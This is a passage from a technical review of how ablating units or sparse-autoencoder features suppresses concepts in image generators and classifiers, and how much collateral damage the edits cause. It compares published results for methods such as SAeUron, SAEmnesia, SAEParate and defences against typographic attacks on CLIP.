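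Some objects are hard to remove even when many units are switched off together. In the 2018 study, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in one layer of a GAN that drew conference rooms. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, where they were as difficult to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the GAN replaced windows with similar objects, such as paintings. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the GAN has learned that the scene requires it. If that is right, the number of units needed depends on the scene as well as the object, and a fixed number will be too small for some scenes and larger than necessary for others.

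Switching off 20 units that caused visible flaws improved the FID against real photographs from 43.16 to 27.14. As a control, switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so zeroing a small share of a layer did almost no harm in itself.

Switching off larger shares of units can damage the rest of the image. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) switched off growing numbers of units associated with flaws. In one picture, a stain in the sky shrank, but the church and the trees deteriorated. Across three datasets, the FID rose faster as more units were switched off. For one texture error, the choice of units mattered more than their number, since switching off 15 hand-picked units removed the error and switching off the 20 highest-ranked units did not.

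### What adding features does to selectivity

Surkov and colleagues varied how many SAE features they used to transfer visual properties between two pictures made from the same noise, such as one of a pig and one of a rabbit. They measured how much the edited picture differed from the original and how well it matched the requested change. In eight of nine kinds of edit, transferring SAE features matched the request better, for the same amount of change, than transferring neurons or whole activations. The exception was deleting an object, the edit closest to suppression.

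As Surkov and colleagues transferred more features at normal strength, the result approached that of transferring the whole activation, apart from the reconstruction error. An edit with enough features therefore loses the selectivity that the autoencoder was meant to provide.

### Choosing the patches

SAeUron edits only the patches where a chosen feature is above its average, so the area of the edit depends on the feature. Cywiński and Deja's heatmaps show that object features are active on the object, while style features are active across much of the background and largely absent from the object. Removing a style will therefore usually change more patches than removing an object, even when only one feature is edited.

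Restricting an edit to a region protects the rest of the picture. When Tousi and colleagues weakened units only inside a mask drawn around the flaw, the content outside the mask changed little. But the restriction can also let a removed object reappear elsewhere in the picture. This often happened in the deletion test, where Surkov and colleagues subtracted the object's features inside its original outline and added background features there. A rule based on activation, such as SAeUron's, should work better in these cases because it can act on the new location too.

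Adding a margin around the detected patches lowered accuracy on other objects in the patch-replacement tests, so widening the region is not a simple fix. To measure how much SAeUron's rule itself helps, a researcher could run the same edit with thresholds from zero upwards and compare suppression and damage at each.

### Choosing the blocks

Different blocks suit different targets. Cywiński and Deja bypassed the cross-attention blocks of Stable Diffusion one at a time and chose the block whose absence most degraded the property they wanted to remove. They selected two neighbouring blocks in the U-Net's upsampling half, one for objects and the next for styles. This test identifies where an edit can have a large effect on the target, but it does not compare how much editing each block would damage benign images.

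Xiahou and colleagues automated the choice of block by scoring the features of four blocks in SDXL-Turbo and picking the block with the highest-scoring feature. This selected the composition block for nudity, churches and parachutes, and the style block for Van Gogh.

Surkov and colleagues got a different result for objects in the same generator. When they counted the features selected for each kind of edit, the detail block dominated for adding, deleting and changing objects, and the composition block contributed little. This surprised them because editing the composition block by hand had strong effects. The likely reason is that their paired pictures shared the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so much of the composition was already the same in both. Xiahou and colleagues compared church prompts with prompts for other things, whose compositions differ. The choice of benign images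 can therefore determine which block an automatic method edits.

Editing only one block may also be too little, because the edit may act on a concept for only part of the denoising process. Lei and Yao trained a single autoencoder on four blocks and all 50 denoising steps of SDXL, which let them follow the same features through the network. As denoising proceeded, activity related to a concept moved from the composition block towards the middle and later blocks.

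Editing all four blocks almost eliminated nudity. On 142 prompts from a standard set, NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, flagged 59 images from the unedited model and one after the edit, in which it detected feet. UCE left 37 flagged images on the same prompts. In a larger test, the edit reduced the cases of detected exposure from 139 to one. The edit is very broad, since changing ten features in four blocks at 50 steps can make up to 2,000 feature changes at each position in the grid. The counts don't measure changes to the rest of the picture, and an image from which the person has disappeared also counts as a success.

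Evidence on the damage from editing more layers comes from GANs. Tousi and colleagues weakened the 20% of units most associated with flaws in each layer, from the first layer up to a chosen stopping point. FID differed little between the earlier stopping points but rose sharply when the edit continued to layers 9 and 12. A separate realism score was best when they stopped at layer 6. They explain these results using earlier findings that early GAN layers handle general properties and later ones handle local detail. Damage may begin at a different depth in a U-Net, whose blocks are arranged differently.

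### Early and late denoising steps

The timing of an edit affects what it can change. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders on the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried to move objects by adding an object's features in one quarter of the picture and subtracting them elsewhere, and to change the style by adding a feature everywhere. Early edits could rearrange the picture. Edits in the middle could still change the style but not the composition, and edits near the end affected only fine texture.

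Surkov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in SDXL with 25 steps. They applied features at every step, from a later step onwards, or in windows of five steps. Editing at every step changed the image most, and starting later preserved more of the original. Features in the style block began to have an effect later than those in the composition block. Cywiński and Deja also found that a classifier became better at recognising styles from about the 30th of 100 steps.

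These results suggest editing objects early and styles in the middle, rather than editing at every step as SAeUron does. But the results come mostly from adding features rather than suppressing them. An object removed by an early edit might return, because the prompt still influences every later step. The image is also very noisy early on, and SAeUron's features do not yet single out the object. Tinaz and colleagues, however, could use features from the very first step to predict where objects would appear. This difference may be partly because they trained each autoencoder for one moment in the process, while SAeUron uses one autoencoder for all steps.

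Xiahou and colleagues report that training on early steps alone is enough for lasting suppression. They trained Concept Acupuncturist on one-step generation and found that its effect persisted when the model took up to 30 steps. This is not a test of early editing, however. The training changes the block's weights, and the changed block runs at every step. What it does test is how suppression and damage change when the same edit acts four times instead of once:

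| Target | Still recognised, 1 step | Still recognised, 4 steps | FID, 1 step | FID, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 5.84% | 2.40% | 36.04 | 39.09 |
| Van Gogh's style | 4.08% | 37.52% | 41.49 | 38.40 |
| Church | 15.60% | 29.60% | 20.01 | 21.79 |
| Parachute | 54.40% | 54.00% | 21.80 | 22.79 |

Going from one step to four barely increased the damage, and for Van Gogh the FID fell. Suppression of Van Gogh's style and of churches became weaker. For Van Gogh, this is partly because the unedited model produced a recognisable Van Gogh style in 42% of images with one step and 92% with four. But the edit also became less effective. With one step, it removed the style from about 90% of the images that would have shown it, compared with about 59% with four.

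Breadth also includes whether the edit acts on the denoiser's run with the prompt, the run without it, or both. An edit that adds $\delta$ to both outputs changes their combination, $u + w(c - u)$, by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues observed the consequence with a feature for tiger stripes: applied to both runs, it left no visible stripes even at double strength. It worked when they added it only to the run with the prompt, and best when they also subtracted it from the other run. In that case the combined change is

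$$-\delta + w\,(\delta + \delta) = (2w - 1)\,\delta,$$

or $14\,\delta$ for $w = 7.5$. Editing more runs can therefore weaken an edit or strengthen it, depending on the signs. SAeUron edits both runs in the same direction, which may be one reason why it needs such large multipliers.

### Removing several concepts at once

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron and competing methods by removing six styles in sequence: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. After each removal, they measured unlearning accuracy (UA) over all the styles removed so far and averaged in-domain and cross-domain retain accuracy (IRA and CRA) for the rest. SAeUron kept suppression high and preserved other content much better than the competing methods, which deteriorated as more styles were removed.

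This is expected from its edit rule, because each style adds one feature per step and multiplying a feature has no effect on patches where it is inactive. After a single style removal, the classifier still recognised the other styles 98.7% of the time. Even if six removals each caused errors on a different 1.3% of the images, it would still recognise about 92%. However, the styles in UnlearnCanvas are unusually distinct, and all of them needed only the mildest multiplier. Removing six animals would be a harder test, because removing cats alone left no recognisable dogs.

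Xiahou and colleagues tested two pairs of targets, generating one image per prompt:

| Target | Blocks edited | Forgetting rate, alone | Forgetting rate, in the pair | FID, alone | FID, in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Different | 98.00% | 98.40% | 89.80 | 106.08 |
| Van Gogh's style | Different | 92.40% | 92.80% | 77.34 | 86.19 |
| Church | Same | 80.00% | 64.00% | 47.12 | 66.61 |
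| Parachute | Same | 40.00% | 42.00% | 50.56 | 66.61 |

Combining the edited blocks for nudity and Van Gogh's style in one model preserved suppression of both, since edits in separate blocks did not weaken each other. Their damage still accumulated because every benign image now passed through both changed blocks, and FID rose by 16.28 for nudity and 8.85 for Van Gogh.

Churches and parachutes share a block, so Xiahou and colleagues trained it on one target and then the other. Forgetting of churches fell by 16 points, and FID rose by 16 to 19 points. Parachutes remained recognisable in 58% of images, so Xiahou and colleagues are generous in describing both concepts as still effectively suppressed. The loss for churches may come from the order of training, because nothing keeps churches suppressed if the second round rewards only removing parachutes and preserving benign images. Training on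 both targets together would show whether the order caused the loss or the two edits conflict within the block.

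## Does the same trade-off appear in models that recognise images?

Suppression can also cause collateral damage in models that recognise images, but the damage is often small. It takes a different form because these models output a label or a vector instead of a picture. Suppression succeeds when the model stops relying on a cue, such as a word written across a photograph. The usual measure of collateral damage is the accuracy the model loses on clean images, which nobody has altered to mislead it.

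Removing a cue can raise accuracy. A classifier that recognises seabirds by the water behind them will do better on seabirds standing in a field if it ignores the background. The damage then appears only in tasks that need the cue, such as telling a lake from a forest.

An edit can damage a classifier without changing the labels it returns. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest one. If "blue jay" scores 9 and the runner-up scores 4, an edit can shrink the lead from 5 to 1 without changing the answer. Accuracy may therefore hold steady until a slightly stronger edit changes many answers at once. CLIP returns a vector, and any change in it reaches the systems that use it, so an edit that leaves classification intact could still harm captioning or search.

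Some image-recognition models label every patch of an image, so changes in the labels show where suppression causes damage. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature throughout an image in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", and the other labels barely changed. They take this as evidence that the features are independent in practice, but they give only examples. Counting the labels that change outside the sandy patches across many images would measure the damage directly.

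### From single units to features

Early experiments on classifiers switched off single units. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately and found that switching off one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

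Averaging hides the loss, as it does with in-domain retain accuracy. In a test set with 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every image in one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Later studies replaced units with SAE features, and some report accuracy on the worst-affected group of images as well as the average.

### Hair colour and backgrounds in CLIP

Joseph and colleagues ablated SAE features in CLIP on two tasks that contain a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, CLIP has to label people as male or female, and the cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds, CLIP has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and the cue is whether the background shows land or water.

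They selected every feature whose average activation was at least $\tau$ higher on images with the cue than on images without it, and set those features to zero in one layer at a time. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ selects more features, which makes the edit broader.

They chose $\tau$ on validation images in two ways. The strict rule looks for the best accuracy both overall and on the worst group, which is the combination of class and cue that CLIP gets wrong most often. The relaxed rule puts the worst group first and lets accuracy on the other groups fall by up to 4%. These are the results for the layers with the best worst-group accuracy:

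| Task and rule | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 92.78% | 93.61% | 77.78% | 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 92.78% | 94.72% | 77.78% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 68.81% | 68.99% | 22.43% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 68.81% | 70.07% | 22.43% | 36.60% |

Collateral damage on CelebA was very small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 720 portraits, 180 in each of four groups. If so, the relaxed edit corrected 16 portraits in the worst group and a net 14 overall, so the other three groups lost about two between them. The strict edit corrected only six portraits. Both gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Joseph and colleagues appear to have used the test results to choose the best layer and autoencoder.

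The relaxed edit did little damage to CLIP's performance on other images, but it left most of the problem uncorrected. On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified more than 63% of the worst group after the edit.

The choice of features mattered. Ablating neurons selected by the same relaxed rule raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to at most 80.56%, and ablating random SAE features had almost no effect. But with one of the Waterbirds autoencoders, ablating random features in an early layer lowered overall accuracy from 68.81% to 64.20%.

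Neither task tests whether CLIP can still recognise blond hair or tell water from land, the abilities the edits are most likely to damage.

Joseph and colleagues also measured how many features can steer CLIP's output. They set one feature at a time to 150 on every patch, since higher values changed nothing more, and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. A feature that moves all the probability onto $n$ words equally scores about $1/n$. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features, or 11%, scored above 0.10, and about 100 of them moved essentially all the probability onto one word.

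The share of neurons that were steerable was similar to the share of SAE features. But the layer has only 768 neurons, compared with 49,152 features, so the features gave access to about 550 of the words and the neurons to about 50.

This test is a poor guide to suppression because it amplifies features. Setting a "dragon" feature to 150 can make CLIP answer "dragon" for any picture, but ablating it changes nothing unless the picture activates it. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can pass.

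### Written words in CLIP

Typographic attacks use a written word to mislead CLIP, which can read some of the text in a picture. To find the features responsible, Joseph and colleagues compared photographs with and without added text. They then added any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already chosen. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, which they suppressed in the last layer.

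The edit lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by 0.7 percentage points. On three sets of attacked images, CLIP recognised the object this often:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| SAE features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Defense-Prefix adds a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text prompt and does not change the image encoder. The SAE edit on its own beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one percentage point, which is about one of the dataset's 110 images. The better argument for the SAE edit is that adding it to Defense-Prefix improves the result on Disentangling.

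In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) suppress whole attention heads instead of features. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head gathers information from the patches and adds it to the class token, an extra vector that CLIP uses to produce its final output.

Liu and colleagues looked for the heads that respond to text by training a sparse dictionary on the outputs of heads in the last fifth of the layers, then giving each head two scores. The clarity score measures how similar the images that activate a head's features are to each other. It is low for text features because those images may share only lettering. The text attribution score measures how much the image patches containing added text drive the features.

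In the selected heads, they shift the class token's attention from the patches to itself. If $a_i$ is its original attention to patch $i$, the new values are

$$a'_{\text{self}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the class token, 0.5 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the text gets 0.25 and the other patches get 0.05. At $\alpha = 1$, both get nothing, so the edit removes everything the head gathers from the image, including what it gathers from patches without text. At $\alpha = 0$, the text gets 0.83, so CLIP attends to text more than it does without the edit.

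Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 steadily improved accuracy on attacked images and hardly affected clean ones, so Liu and colleagues used the maximum. Once they had chosen the heads, a stronger edit cost almost nothing on this test. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy was:

| Edit | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
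| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Heads chosen by clarity, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The largest gain was on Disentangling, where one model's accuracy rose by 46.9 percentage points, from 39.4% to 86.2%. The same edit lowered the model's clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Disentangling has only 171 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 39.4 to 54.4 points.

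The largest model lost more clean accuracy, dropping 3.3 points when heads were chosen by clarity. Suppressing those heads only when they were unusually active reduced the loss to 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on Disentangling from 83.1% to 74.4%. This is the same trade-off, except that the number of heads suppressed varies from image to image.

Suppressing the wrong heads can greatly reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each model, each set as large as the one chosen by clarity. Average clean accuracy fell by between 3.9 and 11.6 points, depending on the model, and the worst set lowered accuracy by 62 points. Suppressing random SAE features usually did far less harm in Joseph and colleagues' tests, probably because most features are inactive on most images, whereas a head processes every image.

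The selected heads respond to lettering in general, including scrambled letters, so suppressing them should make CLIP worse at reading street signs and book covers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this damage, which is the most likely kind, but do not measure it. Their clean images test object recognition, which seldom requires reading. For a system that also has to read, the loss of 0.4 to 1.0 points on clean images is probably a serious underestimate.

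The gains were also much smaller in language models that accept images. Suppressing text-reading heads improved Gemma 3's answers about attacked images by roughly one percentage point, and suppressing random heads worked about as well except on the hardest attacks. InternVL3.5 did not improve significantly.

### When ablation barely changes the answer

Some single-feature edits do almost nothing, even when the feature seems relevant. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish 70 aircraft families, then trained an SAE on the classifier's last spatial layer, a 7 by 7 grid of positions. Sharma chose eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear and cockpits, and tested each on the 50 patches where it was most active.

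| Edit | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set to zero at its most active position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature set to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature set to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |
| Selected patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Selected patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random patch and its neighbours blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

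The features point to parts of the image that matter, since blurring those parts does much more harm than blurring others. But removing a feature takes away little of the evidence in that part. Removing even the most influential of the eight, which was active on the wings and engines of Boeing 747s, lowered the logit by only 0.237.

The effect at a single position is tiny partly because the classifier averages all 49 positions before it chooses a label, so a change there shrinks to a forty-ninth of its size. Blurring is also a much larger intervention, because it can change every feature in a region at once. The classifier was probably confident about many of the test images, which were among the clearest examples of each feature. Images near the decision boundary between two aircraft labels would have been a more sensitive test.

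Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated larger groups of features. They applied DINOv2 to video frames, trained several SAEs on its activations, and used the SAE features to train a simple classifier for 174 kinds of action. They then zeroed the features with the largest weights in that classifier, without retraining it:

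| Features zeroed | Standard SAE | Temporal SAE | Raster SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 10.9% | 17.8% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| 500 random | 18.7% | 17.4% | 14.9% |

With the standard SAE, zeroing the top 50 features lowered performance by 2.8 percentage points, while zeroing 50 random ones caused no drop. Zeroing the top 100 or 500 did less damage than zeroing the top 50. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to the mixture of positive and negative weights. A feature can count for one action and against another, so removing more features can undo some of the errors that earlier removals caused.

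The other two SAEs gave very different results. Training encouraged the temporal SAE to use the same features at the same position in consecutive frames, and the raster SAE to use similar features for adjacent patches. Zeroing ten features caused a 9.3-point drop with the temporal SAE but only a 1.0-point drop with the standard one, although both represented activations from the same model. A small effect from ablation can therefore reflect how the SAE divides the evidence among its features, as well as how the model uses that evidence.

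These edits changed only the input to the simple classifier, which was correct about a fifth of the time before the edits. They don't show what would happen if someone suppressed the same features inside DINOv2.

### Redundancy

The likely reason for these weak effects is redundancy, which means that the model has several sources of evidence for the same answer. An airliner has windows, engines, wings and a tail, and each may activate several features. If $m$ is the correct class's lead over its closest rival and feature $i$ contributes $r_i$ to that lead, ablating a set of features leaves roughly

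$$m' = m - \sum_{i \in \text{ablated}} r_i.$$

The label changes only if $m'$ falls below zero. In Sharma's tests, zeroing one feature everywhere reduced the lead by 0.113 on average, while blurring a patch and its neighbours reduced it by 4.909. Matching the blur's effect would require zeroing about 43 features of average influence, if their effects added up. Adding the effects is a reasonable approximation because little computation follows the edited layer, but the classifier may not have 43 such features for every aircraft.

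Because features are redundant, a narrow edit leaves the model's answer intact, while a broad one affects features that other classes use. Joseph and colleagues had to edit 495 features to weaken CLIP's response to text. The edit did little harm to CLIP's performance on ordinary photographs, probably because few of them depend on text. An equally broad edit against landing gear would be more likely to affect other classes, since most aircraft have it.

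A narrow edit can work when two classes differ mainly in one cue. Suppressing the feature for blue feathers changed the model's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker because the two birds otherwise look alike. Editing the same feature would be less likely to change the prediction from blue jay to penguin.

### Strength curves from permanent edits

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) provides a strength curve for a classifier and an example of redundancy. It suppresses features by changing the model's weights, so the suppression is permanent. Flovik trained an SAE on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 classifier computes just before its final layer. The classifier distinguishes ten very different classes, including churches, golf balls, chain saws and petrol pumps.

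To suppress a feature, SALVE changes the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects neuron $j$ to class $i$:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|).$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$th entry of the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Raising $\alpha$ weakens the neurons that the feature uses most, and the lower limit of zero prevents any weight from changing sign. SALVE therefore has no equivalent of negative scaling.

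This is the same as shrinking those neurons on every image, even when the feature is inactive. Editing the SAE feature itself would instead leave images without the feature unchanged. SALVE's collateral damage may be small with ten distinct classes that rely on different neurons, but it would probably be greater with closely related classes.

As Flovik suppressed the main church feature more strongly, accuracy on churches held steady at first, then dropped sharply, almost to zero. Accuracy on the other classes stayed high. The other nine classes had similar curves with different thresholds, and so did a vision transformer. A sharp drop would be expected if the edit gradually reduces the correct class's lead. Up to the threshold, the edit weakens the evidence for that class without changing many labels.

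Flovik also estimates the strength needed for a particular image. Let $x_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$. Ignoring the lower limit of zero, the edit brings the class's logit, without its constant term, to zero at

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} x_j}{\sum_j |c_j|\, w_{ij} x_j}.$$

Suppose three neurons contribute 6, 5 and −1 to the church logit, and their values of $|c_j|$ are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The estimated $\alpha$ at which the logit reaches zero is $10/(3+1) = 2.5$. But the first neuron's contribution reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$ and cannot go lower, so the logit does not reach zero until $\alpha = 4$. Flovik therefore treats the estimate as a lower bound. It was fairly accurate for ResNet-18 but much too low for the vision transformer.

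A label can change before the logit reaches zero, because another class's logit only has to exceed it. The strength needed to change the label also varies between images of the same class, so a single value of $\alpha$ that is high enough for the most resistant church images is higher than necessary for the others.

One feature that Flovik studied responds to tower shapes, both in churches and in old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which Flovik suggests the classifier can also recognise by their steeples and stained glass. Suppressing this feature to stop the classifier from recognising churches would therefore fail, and would damage its recognition of petrol pumps instead.

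Flovik repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Suppressing a class's main feature still reduced accuracy on that class, but the other classes lost more accuracy than in the ten-class test. The features were also less specific to single classes.

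## Can better features and calibrated strength reduce the damage?

A scaling edit does less damage if its features rarely fire on benign images, or if it changes them no more than suppression requires. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders with labels to get more specific features. Baker used a simple classifier on the generator's activations to find the weakest strength that works.

### Tying each concept to one feature

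An ordinary SAE learns from activations alone. For SAEmnesia, Cassano and colleagues added labels, which they took from the prompts. Every activation that the model computes while drawing a horse in Cubist style gets the labels "horse" and "Cubism". They started from an ordinary SAE and gave each concept the feature with the highest importance score, the same score that SAeUron uses. They then continued training with the objective

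$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_1.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction objective, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ penalises large values in all features. The concept assignment term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CA}}$ is the average of $-\log \sigma(v_c)$ over the concepts $c$ in the picture, where $v_c$ is the value, before TopK, of the feature assigned to $c$, and $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The penalty for a concept is 0.69 when $v_c = 0$ and 0.05 when $v_c = 3$, so training raises the horse feature's value on pictures of horses. The decorrelation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}}$ is the average correlation between object features and style features.

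This objective does not specifically discourage the horse feature from firing on dogs. At 10 denoising steps, cats and dogs still shared their most active feature, so there was as much overlap between classes as with SAeUron's autoencoder. The labels also apply to whole pictures, so training rewards the horse feature as much for firing on the meadow as on the horse.

### Separating concepts across many features

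Kim and colleagues address both problems with SAEParate. They train the SAE so that the overall pattern of active features differs between concepts, rather than reserving a feature for each concept.

For each picture and denoising step, they average the feature values over all patches, giving more weight to patches that cross-attention links to the concept's name. They scale the result to length one and call it $u_i$. If pictures $i$ and $j$ show the same concept, the extra loss for that pair is

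$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07,$$

where the sum runs over all other pictures in the batch. Suppose the batch holds two cats with a similarity of 0.9 and one dog. If the dog is also 0.9 similar to the first cat, the loss is 0.69. If the dog's similarity is 0.7, the loss falls to 0.06. Training therefore pushes cats and dogs apart directly, which SAEmnesia's objective does not do.

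Kim and colleagues also gave the encoder an extra layer, so that it can separate patterns that a single matrix cannot. They tested the parts of the method on an eighth of the training prompts:

| Training | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 58.14% | 96.74% | 97.45% |
| Extra layer only | 47.55% | 96.69% | 97.53% |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82% | 95.23% | 91.55% |
| Both, without attention weighting | 79.41% | 97.28% | 95.56% |
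| Full method | 95.59% | 96.48% | 93.46% |

The contrastive loss accounts for most of the gain, and the extra layer helps only when combined with it. Weighting the patches raises UA by another 16 points, which suggests that background patches dilute the training signal. The full method still lowers CRA by 4 points.

### How much do the new dictionaries help?

On UnlearnCanvas objects, Cassano and colleagues report an average 9.22 percentage points above SAeUron's. That comparison uses their own rerun of SAeUron, and its published scores are much better:

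| Method | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron, published | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
| SAEParate | 95.20% | 95.91% | 94.26% | 95.12% |

Against SAeUron's published scores, SAEmnesia's lead shrinks to 1.55 points. It suppresses 16 points more of the target images (UA) but loses 4 points of IRA and 7 of CRA, so it may only be accepting more collateral damage in exchange for stronger suppression. The published scores are probably the fairer baseline, because Kim and colleagues retrained SAeUron with its official code and got nearly the same figures (77.35%, 95.68% and 95.20%). SAEParate raises UA as much as SAEmnesia but loses only about a point of CRA, which is better evidence that a dictionary can improve the trade-off itself.

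The gap is wider when the target is one object in one style, where SAeUron and SAEmnesia damage the whole style or the whole object. SAEParate removed 94.11% of the target combinations, with accuracy of 93.49% on other objects in the same style and 91.66% on the same object in other styles. Kim and colleagues trained a separate SAE for this test, ensured that at least a fifth of each batch showed the target combinations, and gave extra weight to pushing apart pictures that shared only the object or only the style. These results therefore apply to cases where the researcher knows the targets before training the SAE.

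Removing several objects in turn is a harder test of whether their features are separate. Cassano and colleagues removed nine, including bears, cats, flowers and waterfalls. SAEmnesia's UA was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. SAEmnesia still lost a large part of what it should have kept, although its average of IRA and CRA, 60.9%, was higher than SAeUron's 48.4%.

Kim and colleagues removed five objects. SAeUron's retained accuracy was 87% after the first three, fell to 18% after the fourth, butterflies, and ended at 5%. Its UA was nearly perfect by then, which is expected when a model can hardly draw anything recognisable. SAEParate kept 88% of retained accuracy after all five, but its UA for the individual targets ranged from 67% to 98%. These results can't be used to rank SAEParate against SAEmnesia, because their tests removed different objects and different numbers of them.

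### Do better features allow weaker edits?

Both methods use smaller multipliers than SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues report averages of −6.6 for SAEmnesia and −21.25 for SAeUron. Kim and colleagues use values between −0.1 and −1 for 18 of the 20 objects, though they need −5 for flames and −10 for jellyfish.

An edit's real strength also depends on the feature's average activation, which SAEmnesia's training raises on the target by design, so its edits are not necessarily gentler. In the later study of patch replacement, SAEmnesia pushed about as many activation values out of their normal range as SAeUron did, and about half of SAEmnesia's edited images had artifacts.

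A strength sweep shows more clearly what the better features buy. Kim and colleagues varied SAEParate's multiplier in the test with combined targets. These are the averages with the fewest features selected:

| Multiplier | Target combination removed | Accuracy on images that share its object or style |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.4% | 88.0% |
| −3 | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| −5 | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| −7 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
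| −9 | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| −11 | 96.8% | 83.5% |

The curve has the same shape as SAeUron's: suppression rises steeply while accuracy elsewhere falls slowly and steadily. Changing the strength from −1 to −3 increases suppression by 25 points and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. Going from −3 to −11 increases suppression by another 10 points and lowers accuracy by 2.9. So the trade-off remains, but the loss of accuracy is small even for the images most like the target. Selecting more features made little difference, and at −1 it slightly reduced suppression.

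### What the labels cost

Labels protect the concepts they cover. Cassano and colleagues compared versions of SAEmnesia with different labels:

| Training labels | UA | IRA | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 95.75% | 85.92% | 75.09% |
| Objects and styles | 90.90% | 92.11% | 86.46% |
| Objects and styles, with decorrelation | 91.75% | 93.16% | 88.60% |

When the target is an object, the style labels describe only what the model should keep. Adding them lowered UA by 5 points and raised CRA by 11. A researcher therefore has to list what to keep as well as what to remove, which is easy for UnlearnCanvas and much harder for a general image generator. SAEmnesia has 70 labelled concepts, and Cassano and colleagues doubt that one feature per concept would stay stable with 20,000 or more.

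For a concept outside the list, SAEmnesia suggests using the feature with the highest importance score, as SAeUron does, but this loses most of the benefit. When SAEmnesia was trained on half of the styles and used to remove the other half, its UA was 53%, compared with 51% for SAeUron. SAEParate reached 73% in a similar test by Kim and colleagues, so separating patterns seems to carry over to new concepts better than assigning features does. However, SAEParate's IRA was 83% over seen and unseen styles together, 7 points below SAeUron's.

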